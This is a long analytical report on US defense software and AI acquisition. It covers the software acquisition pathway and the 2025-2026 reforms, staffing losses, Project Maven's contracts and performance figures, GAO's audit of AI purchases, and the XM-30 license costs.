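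The Air Force has not published its statement of need, and the announcement did not mention Block 20 by name. If the new program replaces Block 20, the Air Force could begin a third attempt before it knows how well the second one works in combat conditions. It could reduce that risk by testing Block 20 at a working center before signing the contract, and by requiring the winner to deploy its first release at one center before the Air Force pays for the other 20 centers.

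## The software acquisition pathway and the reforms around it

The Pentagon issued the rules for its software acquisition pathway in 2020, after outside advisers had recommended much the same approach for more than 30 years. Kessel Run's Block 20 has followed the pathway since 2021, and in 2025 the Pentagon told nearly all of its software programs to use it.

### Advice the Pentagon has had since 1987

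The computer scientist Frederick Brooks, who had managed one of IBM's largest software projects, chaired a Defense Science Board task force on military software that reported in 1987. The task force concluded that the Pentagon's main software problems were in management rather than technology. It recommended that programs build software in successive versions, give users early prototypes to try, and buy commercial products where those would suffice. DIMHRS, ECSS and OCX all began after the report. Some of its advice became official policy, and spiral development was the preferred approach when the Air Force planned ECSS, but the original ECSS plan still had no pilots.

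The Board returned to the subject in February 2018 with *Design and Acquisition of Software for Defense Systems*. It recommended that programs create a software factory, the set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together daily, and treat the factory as a key criterion when choosing a contractor. According to GAO, these two recommendations were the foundation for all the others. In its July 2026 assessment of weapon programs, GAO found that fewer than half of those that claimed to use modern software methods had adopted these practices, though the number had risen since the year before.

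In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of mostly technology executives and academics, published *Software Is Never Done*. It called for separate acquisition rules for software and a single budget category covering both development and upkeep. Congress ordered new software rules in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2020. *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (O'Hearn, Smith and Creel, 2026) describes how the Pentagon tested them in pilot programs with the Software Engineering Institute, the Carnegie Mellon University research center where all three authors work. The Pentagon issued interim rules in January 2020 and the full version that October. Work on the single budget category moved more slowly, starting with a handful of pilot programs.

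### From a needs statement to yearly releases

The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020) divides a program into a planning phase and an execution phase. Suppose the Army used the pathway to develop software for tracking spare parts across its depots. The depots' staff would first draft a capability needs statement, a short list of users' needs in order of priority. It might rank finding a part at any depot above forecasting next year's demand, but it would leave screen design for later. The sponsor, an office representing the users, approves the statement and reviews it at least once a year after the software is in use.

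The sponsor and the program manager also sign a user agreement. It commits the depots to lending clerks to try unfinished versions and explain what is wrong with them. It also names who will settle disagreements within the program, for example when clerks want a faster search and accountants want another approval step.

Before the execution phase starts, a senior official called the decision authority has to confirm that the program has the resources it needs and an approved needs statement, user agreement, acquisition strategy, test strategy and cost estimate. The program also needs an intellectual property plan, which should provide, as far as practicable, for regular delivery of the source code, build instructions and data sets another team would need to take over the work. The F-35 program never secured an equivalent for ALIS.

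In the execution phase, the team keeps a ranked list of remaining work and defines a minimum viable product. For the depots, that could be a search tool covering one type of part at one site. If this first product isn't good enough for real work, the team extends it until it is. Either way, users must have a working release within a year of the date the program first commits money to development, and a new one at least every year after that. For software built into a weapon, programmers can make these yearly deliveries to a realistic test environment instead of to users until the military accepts the whole weapon.

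At least once a year, the sponsor and users judge whether the improvements came soon enough and were worth the money. The decision authority is supposed to use this value assessment when deciding on further funding.

The pathway also removed two layers of control. Its programs did not have to go through the Pentagon's joint requirements process, the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), and they do not count as major defense acquisition programs, however much they cost. The Nunn-McCurdy limits apply only to major programs, so a system as expensive as OCX could double in price on the pathway without triggering the review that OCX faced in 2016.

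### How far the rules answer the earlier failures

The one-year deadline is the most useful part of the pathway. CSC started work on ECSS in March 2007. Under the 2020 rules, by 2008 either Air Force logistics staff would have had some working software or officials would have known, four years before they cancelled the program, that it had missed its first deadline. The user agreement addresses a problem in DIMHRS, whose managers went ahead with detailed requirements that the services had never accepted. An agreement could have exposed that dispute early, though it could not have made the Army and Navy accept the same pay rules.

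The pathway suits some kinds of software better than others. The tanker-planning tool at Al Udeid was useful on its own within months, but the Air Force could not operate GPS with any part of OCX until nearly all of it was finished. A small first release of OCX would have had to go to a simulator or a few satellites.

The rules don't automatically stop a failing program. The sponsor who asked for the software also leads the assessment of its value, and may be reluctant to report that the money was wasted. Programs send data to the Pentagon twice a year, but the 2020 instruction allows the data to be used only to assess the pathway as a whole, not to oversee individual programs. The decision to cancel therefore stays with officials who should learn of problems earlier but face much the same incentives that GAO blames for "fail slow" programs.

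### The changes of 2025 and 2026

On March 6, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to make the pathway its preferred route for software development in both weapon and business programs, as Albon reported in *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo* (2025). The 2020 rules had steered most business systems elsewhere. Guidance from the Defense Acquisition University (2025), which trains the Pentagon's buyers, advised acquisition executives to demand a justification from any software program that stayed off the pathway. Programs that switched were to keep delivering software and reuse their existing documents where they could.

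The order also favored commercial solutions openings and other transaction agreements. In a commercial solutions opening, the Pentagon describes a problem and companies propose products or ideas to solve it, so nobody has to write a detailed specification first. Other transaction agreements are exempt from most federal procurement rules, and the Pentagon uses them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. Both are quicker than traditional contracts and attract companies that don't normally sell to the military.

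In April 2025 an executive order required the Pentagon to plan wider acquisition reforms, and Congress added its own direction in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Hegseth announced the main changes on November 7, 2025. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* creates portfolio acquisition executives, who each manage a group of related programs and can move money between them or change what a system must do. It also keeps program leaders in their jobs longer. Longer terms would have helped ECSS, which had six managers in eight years. A portfolio executive would probably have helped DIMHRS less, because only the secretary of defense and his deputy had authority over every service involved.

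The same day, Hegseth ordered the overhaul of the joint requirements process (JCIDS). The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates its replacement to January 15, 2026. Software programs on the pathway had already been exempt from JCIDS for five years, so the change matters more to programs outside the pathway.

In an August 2026 memo, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll gave priority to commercial solutions openings and other transactions when the Army buys software, according to Bennet (2026) in *US Army to Prioritize CSOs, OTAs In Software Acquisition*. In September, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) made these two approaches the default for all programs on the pathway.

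The September instruction also requires programs to examine and improve their business processes before they write any software, which the Air Force failed to do with ECSS. Programs must also obtain enough rights to run, maintain and change what they buy. For software that the Pentagon rents by subscription, contracts should let the government export its data in a non-proprietary format and get help when it ends the subscription. These terms are sensible, but a company that sells the same product to thousands of customers has little reason to hand over its source code. The Pentagon's preference for commercial products may therefore make the rights it requires harder to obtain.

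The services had not finished rewriting their policies by December 2026. GAO compared their plans with the practices of leading companies and found that the plans gave users and other interested offices a say in portfolio managers' decisions. But the plans did not fully adopt iterative development or give those managers enough power to trade one capability against another. GAO attributed this partly to the services' reluctance to give up control and partly to the difficulty of coordinating requirements, budgets and purchasing, which separate offices have long handled. The portfolio executives may therefore have less authority in practice than they were promised in the November strategy.

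### Why so few weapon programs use the pathway

In its July 2026 assessment of the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs, GAO found three on the pathway, up from none a year earlier. Another 48 reported using modern software methods under other rules.

These three programs are weak evidence of a change in habits. Two, a ground system for missile-warning satellites called FORGE and a new generation of military GPS receivers, began on the Pentagon's five-year fast track for weapons. They moved to the software pathway when their five years ran out, and still had to deliver a capability that troops could use. The third, the XM30 infantry combat vehicle, uses the pathway only for extra functions. Its built-in software is on the fast track with the rest of the vehicle.

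A program can also claim modern methods without changing much about how it delivers software. The Air Force describes the software approach in its project to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber as partly Agile, and the project collects comments from aircrews every few months. It has no minimum viable product, because officials say the aircraft needs every flight-critical function working at once. That is reasonable for a bomber's engines, but it means GAO's count of programs using modern methods includes some fairly traditional ones. GAO also warned that the requirements rules on other pathways generally do not follow Agile principles, so overseers may be poorly equipped to judge software delivered in increments.

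Supporters of the reform can fairly reply that these figures are a poor test of it. GAO's sample is aircraft, ships, missiles and satellites, which are not the programs the pathway suits best. The assessment describes programs as they stood around January 2026, ten months after Hegseth's order, and most had signed their main contracts long before that. Moving a program mid-contract takes time. Executive Gov (2025) reports that the Army's personnel system, IPPS-A, was still preparing its second increment for the execution phase in 2025 and planned to seek approval that December.

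The pathway is more common outside the largest weapon programs, though recent totals are hard to find. Federal News Network's *DoD stands up 'SWAT team' to help speed software acquisition* cites a GAO count from before the 2025 order of only about 50 programs across the department. An official quoted in the article said people using the pathway loved it, but that others worried because it moved quickly and skipped some of the usual checks.

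Apparently no public study compares the results of pathway programs with those of similar programs outside it. Even a favorable comparison would need careful interpretation, because managers who volunteered for the pathway before 2025 were probably keener on iterative work, and had more suitable projects, than the managers the order has since pushed onto it. Block 20, one of the better-documented cases, has a mixed record.

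O'Hearn and colleagues work for an institute that helps programs adopt the pathway, and their account suggests that an office can comply with it on paper and go on buying software as before. Some offices copy their old requirements document into the template for a needs statement, which brings back the detail the template was supposed to remove. Others leave out things designers need to know at the start, such as how reliable the system must be. User agreements often involve people too far from the daily work, and program teams still learn about delays too late to act on them. O'Hearn and colleagues give no figures for how often these problems occur, and they recommend their own institute's training materials as a remedy.

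### Fewer people to carry out the reforms

The pathway reduces paperwork but demands more of the program office. Its staff have to meet users every few weeks, re-rank the work, check the contractor's code and negotiate rights to it. In the same July 2026 assessment, GAO asked 48 weapon programs about their staff, and 40 reported problems such as cuts or difficulty hiring. Thirty-seven had lost military, civilian or contractor staff.

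Many of the losses came from the administration's Deferred Resignation Program, which paid civilian employees to leave. From January to June 2025, the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 departures, or 6.3 percent of its workforce. One weapon program lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced only a third of them. Another lost both its most experienced people and junior staff they could have trained.

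Twenty-five programs said a hiring freeze had made it harder to replace people. Even when programs can hire, one estimated that it takes eight months to a year to recruit someone from outside government, obtain a security clearance for them and teach them the job. By then, a program on the pathway should already have delivered its first release.

Twelve programs reported heavier workloads after the staff cuts, and seven reported losing valuable knowledge. In one office, the remaining staff worked through weekends to keep the cuts from delaying the program. These are the programs' own reports, and GAO says nobody can yet measure the full effect. Earlier programs suggest that the offices had no surplus staff to cut. The government lacked software expertise on OCX, and on ECSS it let the contractor lead the requirements work and could see little of the result.

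The November 2025 strategy promises to recruit and train more specialists. Albon's *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* (2025) reported that many observers considered the March order a first step, with changes to funding, testing and the workforce still to come. Staffing has since worsened, at least in the large weapon programs.

### Tracing an imaginary AI program through the rules

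The Pentagon designed the pathway for ordinary software, whose behavior changes mainly when a programmer changes the code. An AI system can also get worse while its code stays the same, because the data or conditions it encounters have shifted from those it was trained on, a problem engineers call model drift. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether the pathway's rules prepare a program office for such problems.

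The two Purdue University researchers took two hypothetical programs through the planning phase on paper, using the rules and official guidance in place in November 2025. The first was an AI system that combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with a person making the final decision. It had to run near the front line with poor communications. The second was a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights from aircraft data, airspace limits and weather. The flight planner served as a control, so where the rules worked for it but not for the targeting system, the problem probably came from AI rather than the pathway in general.

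They rated the documents' guidance on each of five topics. "Explicit" meant that the documents contained a direct instruction, such as a required item, a named role or a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant that the guidance was too vague for different offices to apply consistently. "Absent" meant no meaningful guidance.

| Topic | Rating for the AI targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | No minimum standard for recording where training data came from, how well people labeled it or which version a model used |
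| Testing | Explicit | AI-specific advice is in separate guidance that an office may overlook |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Upkeep after release | Partial | No clear triggers for retraining the model or approving it again |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required document or review to confirm that people can override the system |

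The rules covered every topic at least in part, and the researchers judged the guidance generally adequate for the flight planner. Much of the relevant advice for AI was in the 20 or so documents they read, but not in the forms and reviews that program offices have to complete. An office that didn't already know about drift might never ask its contractor how to detect it. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway for AI, with a required annex on training data and written triggers for retraining, withdrawing or re-approving a model.

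The ratings depend heavily on judgment, and one researcher, who had worked in defense acquisition, assigned all of them, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have agreed. The study stops at the end of planning, before any software exists, and it does not show that vague rules lead to worse systems. The researchers also caution that the study may not apply well to simpler office AI tools.

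The study also used an easy control. It assumed that the flight planner's data came from established sources with known owners and regular updates. Many real programs lack such data, and squadrons have received F-35 parts without their electronic records. The rules would also have given less guidance to a conventional program with disordered data, so the study probably exaggerates the difference between AI and other software. Its finding about retraining is more reliable, because ordinary software has no close equivalent to retraining.

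The September 2026 instruction, which came out too late for the study to cover, fills some of the gaps. Programs must now set measurable performance standards for each AI capability, check them before release and keep monitoring them during use. They must also record the models and significant data sets they use to write or test software. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the instruction classes AI-written code as "unverified input" for which developers remain fully accountable, and that a person must approve any AI changes to functions affecting safety or security.

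But the record-keeping rule concerns AI that helps produce software, and it does not clearly cover the training data of a model that the Pentagon buys and uses, such as the targeting system in the study. Each program also still has to decide how far performance may fall before it retrains or withdraws a model. The instruction exempts software funded from research and prototype budgets until it enters formal acquisition or operational use, so an AI prototype could be well advanced before the standards apply.

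### What the Army's headset says about speed

The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) had several advantages that the reformers want. In 2018 the Army gave Microsoft an other transaction agreement to adapt the HoloLens, a commercial headset, for soldiers in close combat. Microsoft had ample engineering talent and money. The Army used a fast-track process and had soldiers test successive prototypes. Even so, the Army plans to store most of the nearly 10,000 headsets that the program produced.

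Involving soldiers didn't prevent this, because the Army had not set a minimum level of user acceptance that the headset had to meet before it bought the headset in quantity. The Pentagon's inspector general warned about this omission in 2022. In a test that year, soldiers reported headaches, eyestrain and nausea. Office workers can put up with an awkward display for half an hour, but a soldier who feels sick during a night patrol will take the headset off. A product that works commercially may still be immature for military use, and a buyer can learn little about that from the vendor's reputation.

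Defenders of iterative buying argue, with good reason, that the Army abandoned their method at the most important point by ordering thousands of units before soldiers had validated a minimum viable product. IVAS was also largely a hardware program. A team can replace a bad software release within weeks, but a software update can't make a finished headset lighter. On this view, the Army should have bought a few dozen headsets at a time until soldiers wanted to keep them.

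That reply defends the pathway convincingly, because the pathway includes yearly value assessments in which users judge whether the product is worth having. It supports the broader case for speed and commercial vendors less well, because IVAS had both. The 2025 order and the instructions that followed push program offices toward faster contracts and commercial products, and an office can meet both demands on the day it signs a contract. Users may need months to find out whether the product is any good. The Army could have waited for their judgment of IVAS and still kept its fast contract and commercial supplier.

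## Project Maven and what auditors found in military AI purchases

Congress enacted the legal preference for commercial products in 1994, long before the Pentagon's recent orders. In 2016 the data company Palantir relied on it to stop an Army contract for intelligence software. Palantir later became the main software supplier for Maven, the military's best-known AI program. Maven's early contracts didn't specify clearly enough what the vendors had to deliver, which was almost the opposite of the problem with OCX, whose requirements kept growing.

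### The Army's intelligence system and the Palantir ruling

The Army built the Distributed Common Ground System–Army (DCGS-A) to combine 16 separate intelligence programs in one network. After soldiers tried it in a realistic field test in 2012, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, judged it ineffective, unsuitable for its users and unable to survive a cyberattack. By then the Army had spent more than $2.3 billion on it, according to Defense One's *Distributed common ground system comes under fire* (2012). The Washington Times (2012) reported that troops in Afghanistan complained it was slow and unreliable.

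The Army fielded a reduced version without the part that handled top-secret material, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2013 review, *Distributed Common Ground System*. DOT&E found the rest at least as good as what soldiers already had, and the Pentagon approved full deployment in December 2012. The next release was better, and in January 2016 DOT&E judged it effective and suitable but still vulnerable to cyberattack. Users had rated its usability "low-marginal".

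In December 2015 the Army invited bids for a second generation of DCGS-A. It wanted a single contractor to design, build and integrate the system over six years, starting with a cost-reimbursement order. Palantir already sold a data platform called Gotham, which combines information from many databases so analysts can search it all at once. The company said the Marine Corps had used more than 15,000 Gotham accounts at peak. It argued the Army should buy a platform like Gotham first and then hold separate competitions for the functions the platform lacked.

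The 1994 law requires an agency to research the market before it asks for bids. The agency must then determine whether a commercial product could meet its needs as sold, with modifications, or after a reasonable change to the agency's requirements.

GAO, which also rules on complaints about federal contracts, sided with the Army in *Palantir USG, Inc* (2016). Army officials had argued that if the government chose the platform and gave it to a separate integrator, the government would be responsible for any mismatch. This worry was reasonable, given the Air Force's trouble with the Oracle products it bought for ECSS. Palantir also did not claim that Gotham could do everything the Army wanted.

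Palantir then sued and won, and the Federal Circuit upheld the decision on appeal in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018). Two studies done for the Army had recommended combining commercial software with some custom work. In a July 2015 market report, however, the Army said that three functions were not sold commercially and concluded that it could not buy the system as a commercial product. The report included no analysis to support this. The Army did not issue a formal justification until the day after Palantir sued.

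The court held only that the Army had to consider commercial products properly before seeking bids for a custom system. It did not find that Gotham was the better choice or order the Army to buy it. Even so, the law firm Arnold & Porter wrote in *Palantir* (2018) that the case might be one of the decade's most significant procurement precedents. A company with a finished product can now more credibly threaten to block a custom project before the government awards the contract.

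The Army changed its approach and had soldiers try competing products from Palantir and Raytheon in 2018. Users found the new software friendly and useful, according to DOT&E's fiscal 2019 review, also titled *Distributed Common Ground System*. But the test unit had too little group training and no settled procedures for using it.

The Army later chose Palantir to supply a cloud system that would draw intelligence from hundreds of sources. In its fiscal 2022 review, again called *Distributed Common Ground System*, DOT&E said it could not determine from that year's tests whether the system gave analysts accurate and complete intelligence. In the earlier tests, users could not bring in enough data from the required sources, though the Army was adding more. DOT&E also found that the Army lacked the capability to manage the data. Buying a commercial product had spared the Army from developing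 its own platform, but the Army still had to organize the data that went into it.

### From drone video to the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. To build an image-recognition model, people label the objects in thousands of pictures, and the model learns which patterns go with each label. It can then mark likely vehicles or buildings in new video for an analyst to check. By December 2017 the team had deployed its first model to the Middle East, where it processed video from ScanEagle drones, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

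Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested its military work. Palantir stepped in soon afterward and has been the main industry partner since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. From September 2018 to February 2020, the government also awarded three Maven contracts to ECS Federal, one to MORSE Corporation and a research agreement to Carnegie Mellon University.

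In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work on Maven. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, took charge of the image-recognition models. Maven moved to the NGA in 2023 and became a program of record, according to Intelligence Community News' *Palantir expands Maven Smart System*. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for licenses to the Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built software that most people now use to access Maven.

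The Maven Smart System shows information from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources to its version in 2024. When a model detects a possible target in a drone's video, the system draws a yellow box around it. The user can check the detection, compare the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it by distance, fuel and time, and then order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that this process used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

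In May 2024, Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the Maven Smart System to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as space (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, which the contract database HigherGov lists as an increase from $480 million to $1.275 billion. The end date remained May 2029, according to Inside Defense's *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B*, which also mentions a separate Army-led contract worth $99.8 million.

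Officials raised the contract's ceiling, which is the most the government may order, because they expected demand for the software to grow. The increase is not a cost overrun like those of OCX or ECSS. DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract* (2025) reported that questions remained about the Pentagon's plan for the system.

The number of users did grow quickly. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior Pentagon official's figures of about 50,000 for January 2026 and over 100,000 for that September. Much of the growth followed the start of the war with Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all of its commands in October 2026.

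In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year and move its oversight to the Chief Digital and AI Office. He said this would provide stable funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) explains that NGA's program of record covers only the image-analysis part of Maven, so the order created a second one. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested a combined $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

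Under the traditional process, a system becomes a program of record before anyone has built it, but the Maven Smart System already had tens of thousands of users when Feinberg signed his memo. Maven's sequence is close to GAO's advice to hold back the largest commitments until users have a working product.

### What the accuracy and speed figures measure

The earliest published accuracy figure comes from the ScanEagle deployment, where the model was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with roughly 80 percent accuracy about a week after combat trials began. A single percentage leaves out much of what an analyst needs to know, such as how often the model raises false alarms. A model that finds 80 of 100 trucks but also labels 200 bushes as trucks is much less useful than one that finds the same 80 and mislabels five bushes.

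Accuracy also depends on where the military uses the model. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against dense green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Retraining models to correct this kind of model drift is slow because a single algorithm may need 10,000 accurately labeled images.

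The best-known workload figure comes from exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024. With about 20 people using the Maven Smart System, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. The exercises began with simulations and moved to live fire against practice targets, according to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study from a Georgetown University research center. Practice targets don't hide among civilians or move to avoid attack. The comparison also leaves out people who worked elsewhere, such as those who labeled images and maintained the software. A large saving is still plausible, because collecting data from separate systems used to take most of an analyst's time, but 100 to one probably overstates it.

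CSIS reports that the system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before it. Stanley said it helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures are evidence that the software kept working under a heavy load, but they don't measure how many targets it identified correctly or how carefully people checked them. The number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and munitions a commander has, so software cannot account for all of the increase.

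### Contracts without clear requirements

The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined or documented requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Maven used Agile development, which relied on vendors delivering work every week. NGA officials told GAO auditors that the contracts did not clearly specify what those deliveries had to achieve, so the government could not hold vendors accountable for them (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

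Suppose a contract asks a vendor to improve truck detection, and the vendor delivers a new model every week. One week the model finds more trucks in the desert but misses most of those parked under trees. Officials may think this model is worse, but the contract gives them no basis for rejecting it, because it did improve detection in the desert. They could reject it if the contract set a minimum detection rate for each type of terrain and a limit on false alarms.

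The early Maven contracts had the opposite problem from requirements creep. They defined the vendors' obligations so loosely that officials could hardly tell when a vendor had fallen short. Iterative development needs some freedom to change course, but a contract can allow this by specifying how the government will measure each release while leaving the next task open.

The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) had been more favorable four years earlier. It found that officials had monitored the four contracts and the research agreement successfully and according to the rules. Every week they held long meetings with vendors and reviewed spending, and they inspected each version of the algorithms. The inspector general's main criticism was that the team had not written down its methods.

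The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The inspector general checked whether officials enforced the contracts they had, while the NGA officials described what those contracts lacked. The inspector general also noted that the contractors had supplied the performance work statements, which set out the results a contract requires. Officials could monitor that work closely and still be unable to demand more than the vendors had promised.

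Maven officials told GAO that they had since made several changes:

- They wrote increasingly specific AI requirements into follow-on contracts, and were adding metrics and performance standards for the models.
- They gave relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and tested the products before making larger purchases.
- They planned the work weekly and delivered new capabilities to users in 90-day periods called sprints.
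- They wrote more specific terms on who owns the data and what the government may do with it.
- They studied the program's costs over time to produce an estimate that included upkeep.

The team was already using sprints when the inspector general reviewed the program, so they were not a late correction. The small trial contracts are probably the most useful change for other buyers. A trial can test a product on the military's own video, whereas a vendor normally chooses the data for its own demonstration. Dropping a weak product after a trial also costs little. Data rights were harder to settle. The program brought its lawyers, managers and contracting staff together for two days to discuss them, and officials still wanted more training afterward. GAO relied on officials' accounts of all these changes and did not measure whether the models improved.

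### The rest of GAO's AI audit

GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions, covering 44 contracts and agreements that four federal agencies awarded from September 2018 to February 2025. Four were military: Maven, an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT, a targeting aid for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, which provides shared infrastructure and testing services for the Army's AI. The auditors chose these four for variety from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, so the results cannot show how common any problem is.

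Officials at the four agencies and the Department of Commerce described problems in six areas.

| Problem area | Example |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | Veterans Affairs (VA) staff struggled to set criteria for judging bids on a system for benefits claims |
| Rights to data and software | The disaster agency FEMA could not share a model's damage assessments with state partners |
| Slow contracting | VA leaders said a traditional contract can take two years to award |
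| Requirements and contract terms | Maven could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables |
| Testing | Federal standards officials said no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet |
| Price and total cost | A proposed software license for the XM-30 would have cost more than $500 million a year |

Most of these problems also occurred in ordinary defense software programs. The Air Force lacked software experts on OCX, and the Pentagon failed to buy all the data rights it would later need for the F-35. Testing AI differs more from testing ordinary software, because an AI model that passes before the contract award can become unreliable later.

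Project Linchpin officials said that buyers often budget for training a model but forget the computing infrastructure that supports it afterward. This mistake is partly an old one, since upkeep also takes most of the money for conventional business systems. But each additional use of an AI model requires more computing, so a system can become expensive to run as its use grows. The officials also said that the usual plan of five years of development followed by maintenance does not suit AI.

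Agencies sometimes gave up control over a product to get it quickly. FEMA used an existing contract to get an AI tool that helped local communities write disaster plans, because a new contract would have missed key deadlines. The existing terms did not let FEMA require the vendor to test and improve the tool after the award. The agency that manages federal buildings received a chatbot it had not asked for, as an addition to its maintenance software. GAO warned that when vendors introduce AI this way, without contract terms written for it, agencies face a greater risk of unexpected costs and model drift.

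By February 2026, agencies had retired at least three of the 13 systems. One was a VA tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicide risk. VA dropped it in January 2023, before full use, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost. The cancellation was sensible, but officials did not record what they had learned, even though VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff likewise kept no record of telling a vendor that its damage-assessment model confused different types of dwelling.

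GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded such lessons, because their policies did not require it. The Pentagon had received a similar warning in 2022, when the inspector general wrote that Maven's lessons remained inside the team. By the time he published it, the Maven team had documented its procedures, and the Pentagon's acquisition office had agreed to consider them for department-wide guidance. Four years later, every agency GAO selected said it had been left to work out for itself how to buy AI. The four agencies accepted GAO's recommendations to collect and share lessons, but GAO still lists all four recommendations as open.

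### The license price for the XM-30

The Army wants AI in the XM-30 infantry combat vehicle to recognize possible targets in camera images. Officials told GAO that the proposals they received included license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year. At that rate, licenses for the whole fleet would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles.

If the Army kept each XM-30 for 20 years and the price stayed constant, licensing the software would cost $6 million per vehicle and more than $10 billion for the fleet. The fleet's annual bill would be more than three times what the Pentagon planned to spend each year on the average major business system in GAO's 2025 assessment.

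The Army refused and began looking for cheaper terms. It could refuse because no fleet yet depended on the software, an advantage the Pentagon had already lost with the F-35. The proposal may have been only an opening bid, so it's weak evidence of what such software normally costs, but it better supports the case for asking for the full price over many years before choosing a design.

Charging by use is one alternative. The civilian agency that runs USAi, a chatbot service for federal employees, chose usage pricing because it expected most of them to use the service only occasionally. Usage pricing would also save the Army money on vehicles parked in a depot. But the bill would rise sharply in a war, when rationing the software would be most dangerous. A fixed price for the whole fleet, or a cap on wartime charges, would protect the Army better, though a vendor would presumably want more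 money in peacetime.

### How far Maven counts as a success

Maven put a working model in the field eight months after the Pentagon created the project, while ECSS produced no significant military capability in more than six years of contracts. The Maven Smart System also improved through regular use by soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps. The corps repeated its exercises many times, so developers could see where soldiers had trouble and correct the software before the next exercise. CSET presents the system's development there as a rare case in which technology companies, commanders and front-line users worked well together.

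The system has also replaced older software, which ECSS and DIMHRS never did on any scale. Stanley estimated that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). His estimate is loose, and he is an official responsible for the program, but commands' continued demand for access makes it believable that the software is useful.

The case against Maven rests mainly on missing evidence. Most of the favorable numbers come from officials, Palantir or exercises, and they measure speed and use more often than accuracy. The fall from 70 to 30 percent in the Philippines suggests that results in one campaign may be a poor guide to the next. A commander in a new region would need to know how often the models miss targets there and how often they mark the wrong thing. The count of more than 100,000 users doesn't show either error rate, especially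 if most users never check detections against what was on the ground.

The changes that Maven officials described to GAO also apply to NGA's image-recognition program, and they don't show that the Pentagon bought the Maven Smart System as carefully. HigherGov lists Palantir's contract as sole source, meaning the company had no competitor, although the same record labels the award "full & open". Small trials with several vendors protect the buyer only if the large contract that follows is open to more than one of them. The Maven Smart System also relied on a single AI company for its language models until 2026, so the Pentagon depended on that company as well as on Palantir.

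*Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the system has expanded to support logistics, readiness and budgeting. Adding functions to software that people already use is less risky than adding them to an unfinished system. But logistics and budget data come from the same kinds of old, inconsistent records that caused ECSS to fail. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was good at tactical uses of AI but not at understanding its entire data architecture, including how to connect its supply chains.

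The Pentagon also wants the Maven Smart System to support its larger plan to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies. In April 2025 GAO found that this plan still had no guiding framework and no way to track progress toward specific goals. Maven's first contracts had a similar weakness on a much smaller scale. Palantir's current contract ends in May 2029. If the Pentagon wants other companies to compete for the next one, it will need the right to move its data, connections and working procedures to a different product. That right will be easier to negotiate before more commands depend on Maven.

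## Buying frontier models and AI agents

Maven's first models only recognized objects in images. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, can summarize a report, write code or draft a supply plan, and their developers usually sell access to them as a service. The Pentagon has bought several since 2025 and now wants agents built on them.

### The 2025 agreements and GenAI.mil

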